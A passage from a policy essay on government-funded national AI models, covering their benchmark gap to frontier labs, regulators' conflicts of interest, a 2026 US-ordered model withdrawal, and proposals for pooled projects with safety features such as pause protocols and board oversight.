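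The race model also does not cover disasters caused by losers of the race. An open-weight public AI model that ranks tenth in the world could still help someone make a weapon. A public program can therefore add danger without intensifying competition.

### How far behind the public models are

Artificial Analysis, whose index counted towards the Korean contest, has scored several public models. The Korean figures below come from the news site Edaily, and the American comparison for August comes from Money Today (2026). The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) and *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

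| Model | Date | Score | A leading American model at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motif 3 (South Korea) | August 2026 | 47 | 63 |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | August 2026 | 37 | 63 |
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 (South Korea) | August 2026 | 35 | 63 |
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 (South Korea) | August 2026 | 31 | 63 |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | April 2026 | 18 | 60 |

Apertus, the Swiss model, has no score on the current version of the index. It scores about half as high as Llama 3.3 on graduate-level science questions, which suggests it would rank low. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that tracks government-backed AI projects, finds that every national model trained from scratch is far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

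Frontier developers have much closer rivals than Motif 3. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, three points below Fable 5. Motif 3 would have needed roughly 15 more points to affect Anthropic's lead. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, another cheap alternative, was closer, with a score of 52 in August.

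Epoch AI, using a different index, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind. If any foreign competition is making American developers hurry, it is much more likely to come from Chinese companies than from Swiss universities.

Index scores from August and November are not comparable because the tests changed. Upstage's commercial model, Solar Pro 4, scored 42 in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Korean AI lab Upstage has released Solar Pro 4* (2026), but it scores 14 on the newer, harder version of the index. A general index can also miss a specialised model that leads its field.

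Even so, on this evidence, no public model is close enough to the frontier to make a frontier developer move faster. Public money has clearly produced racing only among the contestants in South Korea.

That could change if governments spend much more. The Edaily reporter Kim (2026) describes a Korean shift towards frontier AI as leading models grow to 2–3 trillion parameters. If South Korea spent all of the 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) planned for the new program on H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would get about 1.3 billion GPU hours, or about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the earlier assumptions. That is eighteen times South Korea's legal threshold, and one Korean team could use it to train a very large model. But $3.5 billion is only about a month of Anthropic's recent spending on compute and infrastructure, so South Korea would struggle to stay close to the leading developers for long.

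### When the promoter is also the regulator

A public program can weaken safety without affecting the frontier, for example by creating capable developers that would otherwise not exist. Edaily reports that Artificial Analysis attributes the growth of South Korea's AI industry partly to public investment and the incentives of the national contest. Sarvam built its previous model by adapting a French one, and it scored 8 on the index. With Indian public compute, the company trained a new model from scratch that scored 18. Each new capable developer could release something dangerous, although so far stronger open models have been available before the publicly supported ones.

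Public programs also give governments a conflict of interest. South Korea's science ministry runs the national model contest and also administers the AI Basic Act, under which it would learn of a dangerous model. In Britain, the department that contains AISI also set up the Sovereign AI fund, which has the right to invest in some of the startups it supports. If AISI found a serious fault in one of their models, the department would have a financial reason to want it reported quietly. More governments are likely to face this problem. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that governments are now building AI capacity as well as regulating it.

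The clearest attempt to spare national champions from regulation came in November 2023, when the EU was finishing the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, after France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had campaigned against strict rules. The attempt mostly failed, since the final law kept binding duties. Because the case involved private companies, it shows how governments may act once they want a national champion, but doesn't establish whether lending chips to a developer makes a government want one.

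Two governments have also changed their AI safety bodies. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to guard against foreign rules that burden American technology. This gave an organisation that tests models a role in promoting them. Britain had renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, but the institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities. Neither government cited a public model as its reason, so these changes are weak evidence about public programs.

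The Korean ministry has eliminated strong domestic companies, but none of them over safety. Nobody yet knows what it would do if a company it favoured failed a safety test.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split those jobs in 1974. A country with a national model could similarly let a body outside the funding ministry decide whether the model is safe to release.

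### What a government gains from its own capacity

Supporters reply that a government without any AI capacity has to rely on what foreign companies tell it. Chatham House argues that even selective work on frontier AI helps smaller powers understand the risks of new systems and prepare for disruption. South Korea's safety institute, for instance, can test foreign models in Korean, which a company in California has less reason to do.

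This is a good argument for testing capacity but a weaker one for a national model. The UK's AISI has become one of the most capable government testers in the world without training a model to compete with Claude.

Building a model also gives a country people who have managed a large training run, know where teams cut corners, and can tell when a developer has left an awkward detail out of a safety document. The country keeps this benefit only if those people stay and the government can call on them. If a contest eliminates most of its teams, some of their members may leave for foreign companies.

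A national model could also help a government bargain with foreign suppliers. If the model does the job well enough to replace a supplier's, the government can insist on safety tests or early access before it buys. According to CNAS, a version of Apertus fine-tuned by the canton of Ticino translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout, so the canton can turn Meta down for that task. India is in a much weaker position on coding agents. Artificial Analysis found that Sarvam 105B scored 1.5% on a hard test of coding and terminal use, against 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size.

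A government could use its bargaining power with AI developers to get a lower price or local data storage rather than safer models. Voters and officials may notice those benefits sooner than an extra test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), so customers who had built their work around them went without them for 19 days.

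Demand for national models was already growing before the order. CNAS counted one government-backed project in January 2023 and 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026. Governments launched 41 of these in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months. The order came less than three weeks before the count ended, so nearly all of the 41 must have had other causes.

Governments had stated such fears before the June order. Chatham House cites a Canadian government white paper from November 2025, which warned that another country's legal claims over data stored in Canada put Canada's data sovereignty at risk. Although the white paper concerned access to data and the June order concerned access to models, both problems come from dependence on companies that answer to another government.

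The order may have affected the kind of model that governments want. Most national models with a disclosed base are fine-tuned versions of foreign open-weight models, and three-fifths of those foreign bases are American. A government that has already downloaded the weights can keep using them whatever the US government decides. But SemiAnalysis points out that a lab that publishes its models today may stop, so that users in 2028 would still have only 2027 capabilities. It concludes that a government can fully remove the risk only by training its own model on its own chips.

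Models trained from scratch now make up about 40% of the model projects that CNAS tracks. Their number has roughly doubled every year, which CNAS attributes to worries about losing access to foreign providers. The June order gave those worries a concrete example, but the doubling began well before it. South Korea's larger frontier program emerged after the order, though the growth in the size of leading models is enough to explain that.

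Counts for the second half of 2026 will be more useful. If new projects rose well above 51, and rose most in countries whose public bodies had relied on the withdrawn models, the order was probably part of the reason. It would be stronger evidence if a ministry cited the order when announcing its budget.

In the race model, an event like this raises e, because it makes depending on another country's success look less safe. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk from 23% to 42%. But the leader responds only to its nearest rival. Greater distrust in Switzerland or India would therefore waste money on duplicate models without making Anthropic or OpenAI less careful. Greater distrust in China could affect their caution a good deal.

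The order also creates a problem for safety policy. A government may one day need its power over a model's availability to stop a dangerous release, and that power is much stronger than the threat to withdraw some GPU hours. But each use gives other countries a reason to build models that the government can't reach. CNAS wants Washington to make access to American AI more predictable and transparent. If the government published its grounds for a withdrawal, and gave a notice period wherever the danger allowed, foreign users could tell a safety measure from a trade dispute.

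### Pooling the work

Many national projects repeat each other's work. The three remaining Korean teams can each do about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in six months. If they pooled their compute, they could do one run of about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. They would also need only one full set of safety tests instead of three.

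Merging public programs removes competitors, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend as a way to lower the risk. But it also produces a stronger public team, which could eventually get close enough to the leader to intensify the race. For countries as far behind as these, the first effect is probably larger.

Some pooling already happens. Chatham House mentions OpenEuroLLM, a European family of multilingual models, and SEA-LION, a Singaporean project for Southeast Asian languages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a far larger partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to carry out frontier training runs. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. According to the paper, this would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by one company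 or one state.

The plan depends on frontier training becoming too expensive for nearly everyone else. If better methods let small groups catch up cheaply, outsiders could keep racing. The June order has also made it harder to persuade allies to join an American-led version, because they will ask whether Washington could cut them off from a model they helped pay for. Giving each member a copy of the weights would reassure them, but would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

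*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a more extreme case, in which the US government takes direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. The paper takes no position on whether this should happen. It uses expert interviews to propose seven safety features, some of which would also suit a modest project shared by several countries.

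| Feature | What the central project would do | Use in a smaller pooled project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information escalation | Report risks at set intervals, after each large increase in compute and when a listed ability appears; protect staff who dissent | High: the host already knows how many GPU hours the team has used |
| Pause protocols | Stop at agreed risk thresholds; require evidence of safety before each new stage | High: funders can hold back the next instalment |
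| Board oversight | Give technical experts legal power to block new training runs or wider permissions for a model | High, if the board is independent of the funding ministries |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Have separate staff check risk management and estimate the chance of catastrophe | High: a safety institute could do much of it |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals and plan for theft, attack or an internal power grab | Low while the project is far behind |
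| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries keep agreements limiting AI | Low: few small projects have the expertise |
| Automated research plan | Limit how far AI may speed up the project's own research | Grows as the project's models improve |

The first feature includes an emergency channel modelled on a US intelligence alert system. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The channel would help only if leaders were willing to act on the warning, so Hastings-Woodhouse also wants both staff and managers to be able to trigger a pause.

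The race model gives a reason for concern about the geopolitics division, since knowing more about rivals raises the average risk in that model. But if the division found that the nearest rival was far behind, the project could slow down with little chance of being overtaken. The danger comes from learning that a rival is close, or from officials who exaggerate a rival's progress to protect their budget.

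The main objection to centralising is that it concentrates power. A government with sole control of the most capable AI could use it against foreign or domestic opponents, and no rival developer would have a comparable system with which to expose or resist this. Hastings-Woodhouse lists internal power grabs among the crises to prepare for, and suggests that Congress give the board its authority so that the executive cannot simply overrule it. That helps only while Congress is willing to defend the board. Hastings-Woodhouse also notes that the government might use emergency powers to take so much compute that outsiders could no longer train frontier models, although the legality is disputed. Independent researchers would then find it much harder to check the project's claims.

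Sharing control among several countries weakens this objection, since no single government could direct the model alone. It does less to prevent mistakes that all of those countries would then share. EuroLLM refuses harmful requests far more often than Teuken, and users can see the difference because separate teams built the two models. If Europe had pooled its resources into one model and used Teuken's training choices, there would have been no better public model to compare it with.

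Governments could avoid much of the duplication by pooling safety work while still training separate models. They could share tests in many languages, experts who know both the language and a dangerous subject, and data that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Apertus already uses some of EuroLLM's training data, so such sharing is practical. Test questions would be harder to share because they have to stay secret, and a ministry with its own model would have a reason to pass them to its team.
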